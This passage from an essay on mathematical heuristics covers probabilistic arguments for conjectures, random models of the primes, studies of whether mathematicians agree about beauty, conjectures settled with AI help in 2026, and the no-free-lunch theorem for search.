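1. About 3.3 powers of two and 1.4 powers of five have d digits, which makes about 4.75 pairs.
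2. There are 9·10^(d−1) numbers with d digits. If the reversed power of two were a random one of these, each pair would match with probability 1/(9·10^(d−1)).
3. The expected number of matches at length d is therefore about 4.75/(9·10^(d−1)), which shrinks tenfold with each extra digit.
4. Powers of two below a billion have at most nine digits, and checking them turns up no match. From ten digits upwards, the expected numbers add up to about 5.9 × 10^−10.

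The chance of an exception is therefore less than one in a billion. Without the check of the 29 small cases, the expected number of matches would be about 0.59, so the argument depends heavily on that check.

The digits aren't really random, because every power of five from 25 onwards ends in 25. A power of two that reverses to one of these would have to begin with 52. About 0.83% of powers of two do, close to the 1% expected of random digits, so this pattern hardly changes the estimate. One of them is 2^19 = 524,288, whose reverse, 882,425, *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture* (2014) gives as a near miss. It equals 25 × 35,297, but 35,297 is not a multiple of 5.

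A pattern in the digits can also settle the question. Dyson noted that the corresponding statement about powers of three is easy to prove. Reversing a number doesn't change the sum of its digits, so the reverse of a multiple of 3 is also a multiple of 3, but no power of two is a multiple of 3.

Dyson thought his statement was unprovable because a proof would need some non-random property of the digits, and he assumed that there is none. This part of his argument is weak because the digits of powers of two follow from a simple rule, and a proof might use a pattern that nobody has noticed. Mathematicians have also proved statements that seem to hold just because the odds favour them. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. He split the number of ways to write such a number into a probabilistic estimate and an error, and showed that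 the error is too small to cancel the estimate.

Dyson didn't prove that his statement is unprovable. Since a single match would refute it, a proof that ZFC can neither prove nor refute it would also show that it is true. The same holds for Goldbach's conjecture.

### Conway's games

John Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, argued that simple unprovable truths may be easy to find. He started from the Collatz problem, which asks whether every starting number eventually leads to 1 if we repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n by 3n + 1. Since 3n + 1 is even when n is odd, we can combine that step with the halving that follows. ThatsMaths' *Amusical Permutations and Unsettleable Problems* (2023) gives the usual estimate that each step then multiplies the number by about 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. The average factor is √(3/4), or about 0.87,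 so large numbers should shrink.

Conway studied similar games played with a list of fractions. At each move, the player multiplies the current number by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number. If the only fraction is 3/2, a player who starts from 2^a·3^b ends at 3^(a+b), so this game adds a and b. Longer lists can carry out any computation. Conway gave one list of 24 fractions that works for every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic. For each such theory, there is a starting number from which the game never reaches 1, although the theory can't prove this. The starting number encodes a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory, and the game reaches 1 only if the search succeeds. John Rickard later reduced the list to seven fractions.

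This theorem is about the games as a class, and it doesn't show which other games have unprovable answers. Conway overstated the point when he wrote that in general there is no proof that a game runs forever when it does. A game with the single fraction 2/1, for example, obviously doubles its number forever.

Conway's candidate for a simple unprovable truth uses a different rule, which replaces an even number n with 3n/2 and an odd n with the whole number nearest to 3n/4. Starting from 8, we get 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Conway believed that the sequence never returns to 8, a claim he called *probvious*, short for "probabilistically obvious". He also believed that set theory can't prove this claim.

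If even and odd numbers are equally likely, the average factor per step is √(9/8), or about 1.06. After 200,000 steps the sequence has passed 10^5000. We can also estimate the chance that it comes back to 8. Each step multiplies 1/n by about 2/3 or 4/3, which average to 1, so 1/n behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The chance that such a fortune ever grows by a factor of F is at most 1/F, so the chance that the sequence falls from 10^5000 to 8 is less than one in 10^4999.

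A footnote in Conway's article gives weak evidence against the random model. The sequence that starts from 82 falls by a factor of more than 75,989 over 227 steps in which he expected it to grow by a factor of almost 2^19. By the same fair-game argument, the chance of such a fall from any given point is at most one in 75,989. But Conway plotted six sequences for 20,000 steps in each direction, so a fall could begin at about 240,000 points, and one of this size is not very surprising.

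Conway remarked that published proofs contain fallacies far more often than one would expect his sequence to return to 8. This is true, but the estimated probability of a return depends on the random model being right. To compare his evidence with a proof, we would need to know how often such models lead to false conclusions.

A small chance that a statement has an exception doesn't make the statement impossible to prove. Before checking any cases, Christiano and colleagues estimate a 2.8% chance that some positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, yet Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that none do. Conway relied on a small chance of this kind when he said in a postscript that the Collatz conjecture itself is very likely unprovable. A sequence that starts near a googol (10^100) can rise enormously and then fall back, with about a one in a googol chance of hitting its starting number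 on the way down. He thought nobody is likely to prove that large cycles don't exist, because this chance is positive.

### Connections that people missed

For a³ + b³ = c³, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, very few of them small, but the equation has none. The method assumes that solutions of different sizes are independent, but every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through an algebraic identity. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

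For a similar equation, the probabilistic method gave a better prediction than Leonhard Euler's. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, while the probabilistic estimate gives infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The best-known random model of the primes also gives some false predictions. In 1936 Harald Cramér replaced the primes with a random set that contains each number n independently with probability 1/ln n. In such a set, every interval of length (ln x)³ near a large x contains close to (ln x)² members, and the relative error shrinks to zero as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that, however far out we go, some intervals of this length contain more than (ln x)² primes by a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer by a fixed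 percentage.

Divisibility by different small primes is not independent here. Over a long range, half of all numbers are not divisible by 2 and two-thirds are not divisible by 3. Multiplying such fractions for the six primes up to 13 shows that about 19% of numbers are divisible by none of them. But 30,030 is the product of those six primes, so 30,030 + h is divisible by one of them whenever h is. We would expect about three of the fifteen numbers from 30,032 to 30,046 to be divisible by none of the six primes, but there are no such numbers in that range. Maier looked near multiples of the product of many more primes, where the surplus or shortage persists over longer intervals.

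Cramér's model is also misleading about how often π(x), the number of primes up to x, is above its expected value, which is approximately li(x), the integral of 1/ln t up to x. In a random set, the count would be above li(x) about as often as below it. But π(x) is below li(x) for every x checked directly, up to 10^19. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the difference nevertheless changes sign infinitely often, and the earliest known region where π(x) is larger is near 1.4 × 10^316.

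The model draws each number separately, which leaves out a connection between primes and the squares of smaller primes. According to a formula of Bernhard Riemann's, li(x) approximates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the number of cubes, and so on. The squares account for part of this total, so π(x) tends to fall short of li(x) by about √x/ln x. Similarly, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1, because the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1.

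The random model correctly predicted that the Mertens conjecture was false, even though every checked case supported it. The conjecture gives a number the value +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number, and 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that the sum of these values up to n never exceeds √n in absolute value. This holds for every n up to 10^16, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample.

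The signs are not independent, and their total behaves like a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the total at a given large n would exceed √n about one time in five. Over the range people have checked, the waves cancel more than coin tosses would. Odlyzko and te Riele showed that enough of the waves eventually reinforce one another for the total to exceed √n.

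These failures give little reason to doubt Goldbach's conjecture. Maier's theorem concerns a fixed percentage error, and the sign of π(x) − li(x) depends on a tiny difference between two large quantities. Goldbach's conjecture requires only one pair of primes for each even number, and for large even numbers the random model predicts an enormous number of pairs.

### What makes mathematicians confident

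The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, used Goldbach's conjecture to examine where such confidence comes from. A random model that allows for small divisors predicts roughly how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. It predicts about twice as many ways for multiples of 3 as for other even numbers of similar size. There are nine ways for 90 but only four each for 88 and 92, partly because 90 is also a multiple of 5. Tables for much larger numbers match the predictions closely.

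Following George Pólya, Gowers explained why this is better evidence than a list of even numbers that pass the test. Suppose we give a model a 50% chance of being right, and it makes a prediction that would have a 1% chance of coming true if the model were wrong. If the prediction comes true, our confidence in the model should rise to 99%. If the prediction had a 90% chance of coming true even if the model were wrong, our confidence should rise to 53%. Most large even numbers would be sums of two primes even if Goldbach's conjecture were false, so finding one more that passes adds very little evidence. Accurate predictions of the number of ways to write even numbers as such sums would be hard to explain if the model were badly wrong.

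Mathematicians can give a probability to a statement that is already either true or false. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200 and added them to 1,000,000. Before checking, he put the chance that the result was prime at 7%, because about 7% of numbers of that size are prime. The result, 1,006,441, is prime. The 7% was the approximate proportion of primes among the numbers he might have obtained by similar methods.

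Goldbach's conjecture doesn't belong to such an obvious class, so Gowers suggested that people who call it almost certainly true are really judging whether a certain kind of reason exists. His *no-coincidence principle* is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If a huge even number n were not a sum of two primes, then n − p would be composite for every prime p below n. That would be an outrageous coincidence, and centuries of work on the primes have revealed no sign of a reason for it.

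But a reason can exist without anyone suspecting it. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…. Gowers accepts that someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it is a whole number. The number is the sum of a series that begins 640,320³ + 744, and the remaining terms are tiny but not zero. Anyone who knows that 163 has special properties in number theory will put the number in a different class and judge the coincidence differently.

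Gowers was less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, and gave it at least a 90% chance of being true. One reason for caution was Odlyzko's observation that the zeta function reaches its typical behaviour very slowly, so even zeros far beyond the reach of most calculations might not be representative. The calculations that supported the Mertens conjecture were unrepresentative in the same way, and the conjecture turned out to be false.

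### Attempts to state the rules

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could apply these heuristics without relying on a mathematician's judgement. One difficulty is deciding which corrections to allow. If we could prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, we could choose the property to support almost any conclusion. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that an estimate is too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

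The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, has also tried to make Gowers's principle precise in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. In a random circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs end in ten 0s. Each has a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten 0s, so we expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none do is less than one in 10^444. Yet in a circuit that flips every bit, none do, for the obvious reason that the final 0s all become 1s.

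The conjecture is that some fast program can recognise such reasons. For every circuit without hits, some fairly short advice would lead the program to accept the circuit, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would. The center thinks that if the conjecture is true, ZFC probably can't prove it, because some circuit might have no hits purely by chance. This repeats Dyson's reasoning and has the same weakness.

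In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to the narrower goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of estimating a program's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates how this differs from sampling, using the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check a million of them and find a share of 50.1%. Sampling would give an estimate of 50.1% for the whole range. The center's method would count the checked numbers exactly and assume 50% for the rest, for a total of about 50.0001%, unless someone supplied an argument that the rest are biased too.

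The center accepts that such an estimate could be very poor if the values are connected, but claims that there would then be a better heuristic argument that accounts for the failure. Maier's theorem and the bias in π(x) fit this claim, but mathematicians have managed to explain both of these failures. An unexplained failure wouldn't refute the claim either, because someone could always say that the explanation hasn't been found yet.

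Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that a method of this sort works for one kind of problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they estimated the average output of neural networks with random weights without running the networks on any inputs. Their method carries averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics from one layer to the next and leaves out the rest. For networks of fixed depth whose units compute polynomials, they proved that the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when high accuracy is needed. In tests on networks with a different kind of unit and four hidden layers of 256 units each, its mean squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computation. The proof bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so it gives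 no guarantee for a single fixed object such as the sequence of primes.

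## How often does a sense of beauty pick out the truth?

Anyone can check the predictions of a random model of the primes against a table of primes. A feeling that an idea is beautiful makes no numerical prediction, so to learn how far to trust it we have to count how often people who had the feeling were right. Researchers have mostly measured whether mathematicians agree about beauty, which is easier. Agreement matters because reliable judges can't disagree much. If two people each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they give different answers to at most 20% of them, but people can also agree and all be wrong.

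### Do mathematicians agree about beauty?

In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates which of two equations was more beautiful. Each person judged 20 pairs drawn from 20 equations. To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly picked two subgroups of 12 people from the same group and compared the scores that each gave the equations. The correlation was about 0.7 in all three groups, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first.

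In a second experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs. They agreed slightly less (0.64), and their top choice was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

Other researchers have found much less agreement. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate one proof from a published collection of supposedly perfect ones. About 60% placed it below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale and 32% above. Sa and colleagues suggest that mathematicians rank things in much the same order but use rating scales differently, as a strict examiner and a lenient one may rank ten essays identically but fail different numbers of them. This is plausible, but someone deciding whether to believe a single conjecture needs to know whether it is beautiful enough, and the mathematicians disagreed on that kind of question.

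A mathematician's judgment of beauty can also change over time. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and his colleagues, 15 mathematicians rated the beauty of 60 equations and rated them again two or three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61.

It is also unclear what the word "beautiful" measures. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each participant then rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four largely separate dimensions, which the researchers called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. These are some of the correlations with "beautiful":

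| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| rigorous | 0.22 |
| accurate | 0.21 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| plausible | −0.02 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was too small to distinguish from zero, although many mathematicians have said that beauty is largely simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so they are the ones that come to mind when someone asks for a beautiful example. Sa and colleagues found that shorter equations tended to be judged more beautiful. For the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered the predicted score by nearly a quarter of the range. For the Chinese mathematicians, the effect was weaker and might have been due to chance. These findings about equations don't contradict the result for proofs, because the length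 of an equation is very different from the simplicity of a proof. Sa's doctoral thesis concludes that mathematicians generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about the criteria.

The weak correlation with "accurate" isn't evidence that beauty has little to do with correctness. The participants had chosen proofs from papers and books, so most of the proofs were presumably valid. That would leave too few incorrect proofs to test whether beautiful proofs are more likely to be correct.

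Some mathematical taste may be impossible to capture in a list of criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected verdicts that mathematicians had given in their work, such as votes for answers on a mathematics forum and decisions to accept contributions to a library of formal proofs. They trained one model directly on the texts and verdicts, and others on scores for criteria that someone could state in words or code. The first model predicted the verdicts better, by 8% to 26% depending on the task. This fits Poincaré's remark that mathematicians feel rules they can hardly state. It also counts against his view that no machine could apply such rules, since the model learned some of the unstated part from examples. But the model learned what mathematicians like, and votes on a forum don't show whether what they like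 is true.

People with little mathematical training share some of these impressions. Johnson and Steinerberger (2017), in *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics*, asked people recruited online to rate how similar four short arguments were to four landscape paintings. For 156 of 211 participants, the ratings correlated positively with the average of everyone else's. About half would have done so by chance. All four arguments were valid, so this experiment didn't test whether people can use such impressions to tell truth from falsehood either.

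### Feelings tested against right answers

The psychologist Rolf Reber and two colleagues tested this with very simple mathematics. They showed people additions made of dot patterns instead of numerals and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. Some of the patterns were symmetric. According to *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (2008), people accepted the symmetric sums more often, whether or not the sums were correct.

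If symmetry had made the dots easier to count, people would have accepted more of the correct sums and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose they accept 80% of correct sums and 30% of wrong ones when the patterns are irregular, and 88% and 38% when the patterns are symmetric. They have become more willing to say yes, but no better at telling correct sums from wrong ones. The experimenters varied symmetry independently of correctness, so relying on it couldn't help. The result shows that people use a pleasing appearance as a sign of truth, but it doesn't rule out that this works in mathematics, where symmetry and truth might be connected.

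Sudden insight has a better record. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved short puzzles and said whether each answer had come suddenly or step by step. In one set of word puzzles, 94% of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78% of the others. In a set of visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 63%.

Part of the difference may come from the time limit. Someone who is working step by step when time runs out can offer a partial result as a guess, while someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer. Most of the wrong answers given in the last few seconds came from step-by-step work. The puzzles also had short answers that people could recognise once they thought of them, whereas nobody can tell that a conjecture about all numbers is true by looking at it.

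Experimenters can also produce the feeling of insight artificially. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave 300 people factual claims in which one word was scrambled, so people had to solve an anagram to read the claim. In 2020 they reported that people rated the claims as truer after solving the anagram, even when the claims were false. The effect was larger when people reported an "aha" feeling. Solving the anagram correctly has no bearing on whether the claim is true. In a later experiment by Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and others, people studied lists of related words, then saw anagrams that looked like another word on the same theme but spelled something different. Some gave the expected but wrong word and had a feeling of insight as they did so.

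These experiments are compatible, because a feeling can accompany correct answers most of the time and still be easy to trigger in other ways. Mathematicians who feel an insight therefore have to ask what caused the feeling. If they have just proved a hard lemma, their pleasure in it may make a related conjecture seem right even though the lemma doesn't support it.

Feelings of error may be useful too. Miyata-Sturm (2024), in *Aesthetic Feelings in Scientific Reasoning*, cites an experiment on mental arithmetic in which people's sense of whether they had made an error was right in almost 90% of trials. People who made few mistakes and never felt any errors would also score highly, so to judge the feeling we need to know what share of their actual errors people felt. Miyata-Sturm also notes that people tend to mistake ease for truth. A claim they have heard several times is easier to take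 in, and so seems truer.

### The conjectures settled in 2026

Laboratory puzzles are very different from research, so the history of mathematics might provide a better test. In 2026 AI systems settled many old problems. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, counts several hundred difficult ones in two or three months, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture. For five well-known statements settled that year, we can compare the outcome with mathematicians' reasons for believing them.

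Erdős's *unit distance conjecture* of 1946 is about how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than n such pairs when n is large, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May.

The *Jacobian conjecture* is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near every point. Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether another polynomial map must then undo the whole map. By July, a counterexample found with an Anthropic model had shown that the answer is no in three or more dimensions. Any such counterexample sends two different points to the same place, so it is easy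 to check.

Simple methods take about n² steps to find out whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. The *3SUM hypothesis* was that no method takes n^c steps for any c below 2. The *shortest-paths hypothesis* was the corresponding claim, with the exponent 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of both, based on a proof by an Anthropic model, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

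An AI-assisted proof in November showed that the Riemann hypothesis, which places certain zeros of the zeta function on a single line, is true.

There seems to be no survey of what experts expected in all five cases, so we have to infer the grounds for belief from what they knew. Each statement had survived attempts to refute it, and each also had something to please a mathematician:

| Statement | Outcome | Failed attempts to refute it | Appeal to taste |
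|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | False | No known arrangement did much better than a grid | A regular pattern is nearly the best |
| Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | No counterexample in more than 80 years | A condition near each point settles what happens everywhere |
| 3SUM hypothesis | False | No method with a smaller exponent | The exponent is exactly 2 |
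| Shortest-paths hypothesis | False | No method with a smaller exponent | The exponent is exactly 3 |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | More than ten trillion zeros checked, all on the line | All the zeros lie on one line |

For the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, failed attempts mattered far more than taste. Computer scientists used the hypotheses mainly as working assumptions, to explain why they couldn't solve other problems faster. They had shown that a faster method for any of many other problems would refute one of the hypotheses, so their failures to find one seemed to support the hypotheses. But if several of those problems are essentially the same, the failures may all have had the same cause, that nobody had thought of the right idea.

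In an early version of the 3SUM hypothesis, every method needs at least some fixed fraction of n² steps. Allan Grønlund and Seth Pettie refuted this in 2014 with a method that was faster by a little less than a factor of log n. Researchers then adopted the weaker claim that no method can lower the exponent below 2.

For the unit distance conjecture, failed attempts and taste aren't independent evidence. People tried grids and similar patterns partly because regular patterns are attractive, so their failed searches for something better stayed within the range that taste had suggested. The upper limit proven in 1984, which grows like n^(4/3), had left plenty of room for a better arrangement.

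The Jacobian conjecture holds for polynomials of degree two in any number of variables, and T. T. Moh had confirmed it for two variables up to degree 100. But in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk had found that a similar claim fails for real numbers if the determinant can vary without reaching zero. Doubters could cite this as a case where local information had failed to settle a global question, though admirers of the conjecture could object that Pinchuk had changed the conditions.

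The Riemann hypothesis had other kinds of support. The random model of the primes predicts it, and André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved related statements about equations over finite number systems. Gowers gave it at least a 90% chance in 2023, though J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false. The hypothesis's success fits Gowers's view that accurate predictions count for more than a long list of cases that pass. But related theorems can also mislead. Jiří Matoušek proved in 2011 that the number of unit distances grows almost in proportion to n for most ways of measuring distance in the plane, but this isn't true of ordinary distance.

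On this record, four out of five attractive and well-tested statements were false. But famous open problems are a biased sample, so this doesn't show that beauty is usually misleading. Suppose that mathematicians find 1,000 conjectures beautiful and 900 of them are true. They soon prove 880 of the true ones and refute 80 of the false ones. The remaining 40 become famous because they are hard to settle, and half of them are false, even though 90% of the original conjectures were true. The sample can also be biased toward true conjectures. If false conjectures usually have small counterexamples that a computer finds quickly, most of the conjectures that remain open will be true.

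The record is hard to use for three more reasons. The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were refuted together, so they hardly count as two separate failures. False conjectures may also be easier for an AI system to settle, since a single counterexample can refute a conjecture, while a proof may take hundreds of pages. The five statements were also picked for their fame and are a small part of the several hundred that Srivastava counts. A fair test would take a long list of open conjectures and record ratings of beauty and confidence before any were settled.

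### Why beauty might go with truth

Philosophers have offered several explanations of why beauty might be a sign of truth. They make different predictions about when the sign should work.

The philosopher James McAllister thinks past successes shape what people find beautiful. In *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, he argues that observers project beauty onto theorems and proofs that have properties they value, such as symmetry, and that beauty isn't itself a property of the theorem or proof. The properties that a community values change over time. In work on physics, he called the process behind these changes the *aesthetic induction*. If a successful theory has some property, scientists come to like that property and expect later theories with it to succeed. If theories without it do better, they gradually stop caring about it.

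McAllister's example from physics shows how taste can mislead during such a change. Many physicists found Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics of 1925 repulsive, partly because they weren't used to matrices and partly because it gave no picture of what particles were doing. They soon welcomed Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics, which they found far more attractive. The two theories make the same predictions, so the more attractive one was no more successful. McAllister describes a similar tension over long computer-assisted proofs, such as the 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which a computer checked some 2,000 cases. Mathematicians accepted that the question was settled, but many went on looking for a proof that a person could grasp as a whole.

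On this theory, taste should be a useful guide to problems that resemble past successes and a poor one when mathematics changes direction, though the theory doesn't guarantee that taste will help even with familiar kinds of problems. McAllister saw little evidence that scientists had yet found any aesthetic property that goes with empirical success. He defended the induction by arguing that if such properties exist, scientists are as likely to find them this way as by any other method.

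Miyata-Sturm argues that while we work on a theory, our minds also monitor how the work is going, mostly without our noticing, and we experience the result as a feeling. A theory feels elegant when it is easy to work with, coherent and consistent with what we already know, and messy when it causes trouble. Her main example is a few geologists in the 1960s who explained stripes of magnetised rock on the sea floor by supposing that new floor forms at ocean ridges and records reversals of the earth's magnetic field. They found the idea so elegant that they set aside some observations that seemed to contradict it, and those observations turned out to be misleading.

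Her account is about science, where data contain errors and a theory that fits every observation may be fitting the errors too. A proof has no such errors to ignore, and if one step fails, the proof fails, however well the rest fits together. The account applies better to conjectures. An expert who knows hundreds of theorems may sense that a new claim conflicts with some of them before working out which, as Hadamard said he could sense a mistaken calculation. But familiarity also makes work easier, so an idea may feel as if it fits because it resembles what the mathematician has read most often.

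Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024), in *Reflecting on beauty*, treat beauty as an objective property of mathematics. They define beautiful mathematics as mathematics in which "a great deal of the entire mathematical world is reflected". They consider a cube more beautiful than a cone because it belongs to more branches of the subject. It is a polyhedron, it is the set of points within a fixed distance of a centre under a certain way of measuring distance, and it has the same symmetries as the octahedron. They compare mathematicians to a horse trainer described by the physicist Steven Weinberg. When the trainer calls a racehorse beautiful, he is giving an opinion about whether it will win races.

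This explains well why beautiful ideas are often important, because an idea with many connections has many uses. The inference from importance to truth is much weaker. Computer scientists had connected the 3SUM hypothesis with many other problems, and number theorists had derived hundreds of results from the Riemann hypothesis, but these connections didn't show which of the two was true. Someone could answer that a false statement reflects no mathematics and so only seemed beautiful. Beauty would then be no help in judging truth, which is also the problem with Došen and Adžić's similar claim.

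In *Beauty Leads to Truth*, Fu defends a narrower claim about physics, that ugliness, meaning inconsistency, leads to falsehood. The physicist Paul Dirac rejected the new quantum electrodynamics around 1950 because it was ugly. Fu traces his complaint to the theory's way of discarding infinite quantities, which might have hidden a contradiction. Fu argues that the only non-circular reason to reject inconsistent theories is that, historically, they have been less successful than the consistent theories that replaced them.

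In ordinary mathematics, Fu's principle needs no historical argument, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. But the principle does little to help a sense of beauty pick out the truth, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods and mathematicians can't see inconsistency at a glance. They trusted Frege's law, which led to a contradiction, and doubted the consistency of Quine's New Foundations, which has since been proved.

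### Does beauty come after success?

A sceptic can accept that celebrated theorems are beautiful but argue that mathematicians may call them beautiful because they have succeeded. If so, the long list of beautiful truths is no evidence that beauty helps anyone find them.

Some experiments support part of this view. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein repeated their test of a single proof with 203 mathematicians, and told half of them that it came from the collection of supposedly perfect proofs. Pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who weren't. Applied mathematicians did not, perhaps because the collection is less famous among them. Sa and colleagues describe another experiment, in which both mathematics students and other students gave higher ratings to equations they already knew.

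Reputation can't explain everything, though. In the ranking of 20 equations, those whose descriptions named more mathematicians didn't score higher. This is a crude test, since one very famous name may count for more than three obscure ones. Papert's participants also showed excitement on reaching p² = 2q², an equation that nobody had told them to admire.

Srivastava disagrees with the sceptic and calls beauty one of the most reliable signals that we have found the right way to see something. But his own example fits the sceptic's account rather well. In most algebraic systems, a list of two elements contains more information than a single element. In 1962 William Leavitt constructed systems in which a single element has exactly the same structure as a list of n elements. About four decades later, algebraists recognised these systems as the simplest members of a large family, each of which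 comes from a diagram of points and arrows. Leavitt's diagram is one point with n loops. The beauty that Srivastava describes lies in these later connections. Beauty may have guided the people who found the larger family, but it can't have been their evidence for the theorem, which Leavitt had already proved.

Memory makes the problem worse. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought that people come to understand a piece of mathematics slowly but later remember the key idea as a sudden insight. If he was right, even honest stories about beautiful insights that proved correct are unreliable. The sceptic's explanation and McAllister's can both be true. A community that calls its successes beautiful will train its members to look for the same features next time, which may help if the next problem is similar.

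### Statements that the axioms leave open

All of this evidence comes from statements that mathematicians could check. The sums, puzzles and anagrams had known answers, the equations and proofs came from established mathematics, and mathematicians proved or disproved each of the five statements from 2026. There is hardly any evidence about statements that are independent of the usual axioms.

We know whether some independent statements are true, but they don't help much in judging how often a sense of beauty picks out the truth. Mathematicians believed Goodstein's theorem because he had proved it, long before anyone knew that it was independent of PA, so the case doesn't test whether beauty would have led them to the right answer without a proof. Even set theory's best prediction, the determinacy of Borel sets, turned out to be provable in ZFC.

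The proposed explanations give little reason to expect that a taste which works for provable statements will also work for independent ones:

- If taste learns from success, it has learned almost entirely from theorems that mathematicians proved from familiar axioms.
- If the feeling of elegance detects conflicts with known theorems, it has nothing to detect here. When ZFC neither proves nor refutes a statement, neither the statement nor its negation contradicts any theorem of ZFC.
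- If ugliness is inconsistency, it can't decide between the two sides, because adding either the statement or its negation to ZFC gives a consistent theory.

The idea that beauty reflects a wide range of mathematics works better, since one new axiom may connect more fields than its rival. Projective determinacy has this kind of support. But the 3SUM hypothesis also had a wide range of connections, and a proof eventually showed that it was wrong. Forcing axioms and V = Ultimate L appeal to different tastes and give opposite answers to the continuum hypothesis, and no proof from the present axioms can show which answer is wrong.

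## Is there an objectively best search method?

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that, in one precisely defined setting, no search method does better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. In that setting, people who disagree about which idea looks promising can't use average performance as a neutral way to rank their methods. How much this matters for mathematics depends on how closely mathematical problems resemble that setting.

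### The theorem and a small example

A search method can be used to find, for example, the highest value of an unknown function that assigns one of finitely many values to each point in a finite set. The method queries one point at a time and uses all the values obtained so far to choose the next point. The function is a *black box*, meaning that these queries are the method's only source of information about it.

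Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average under these assumptions:

- The sets of points and values are finite.
- Only queries at new points count, because a method that revisits points wastes queries.
- The score depends only on the values found, and not on computing time, for example.
- The average runs over all possible functions and gives each the same weight.

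A method that climbs towards high values therefore does not, on average, find the highest value any sooner than one that heads for low values or picks points at random.

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, credits the computer scientist Joseph Culberson with an easy way to see why. Choosing a function at random from all possible functions is the same as rolling a die for each point's value when the method queries that point. Earlier rolls carry no information about the next one, so no choice of points can help.

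Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points in a row, with at least one 1. We want to find a point with the value 1. There are seven such functions, and we can write 001 for the one whose only 1 is on the right.

| Function | Queries, searching from the left | Queries, searching from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
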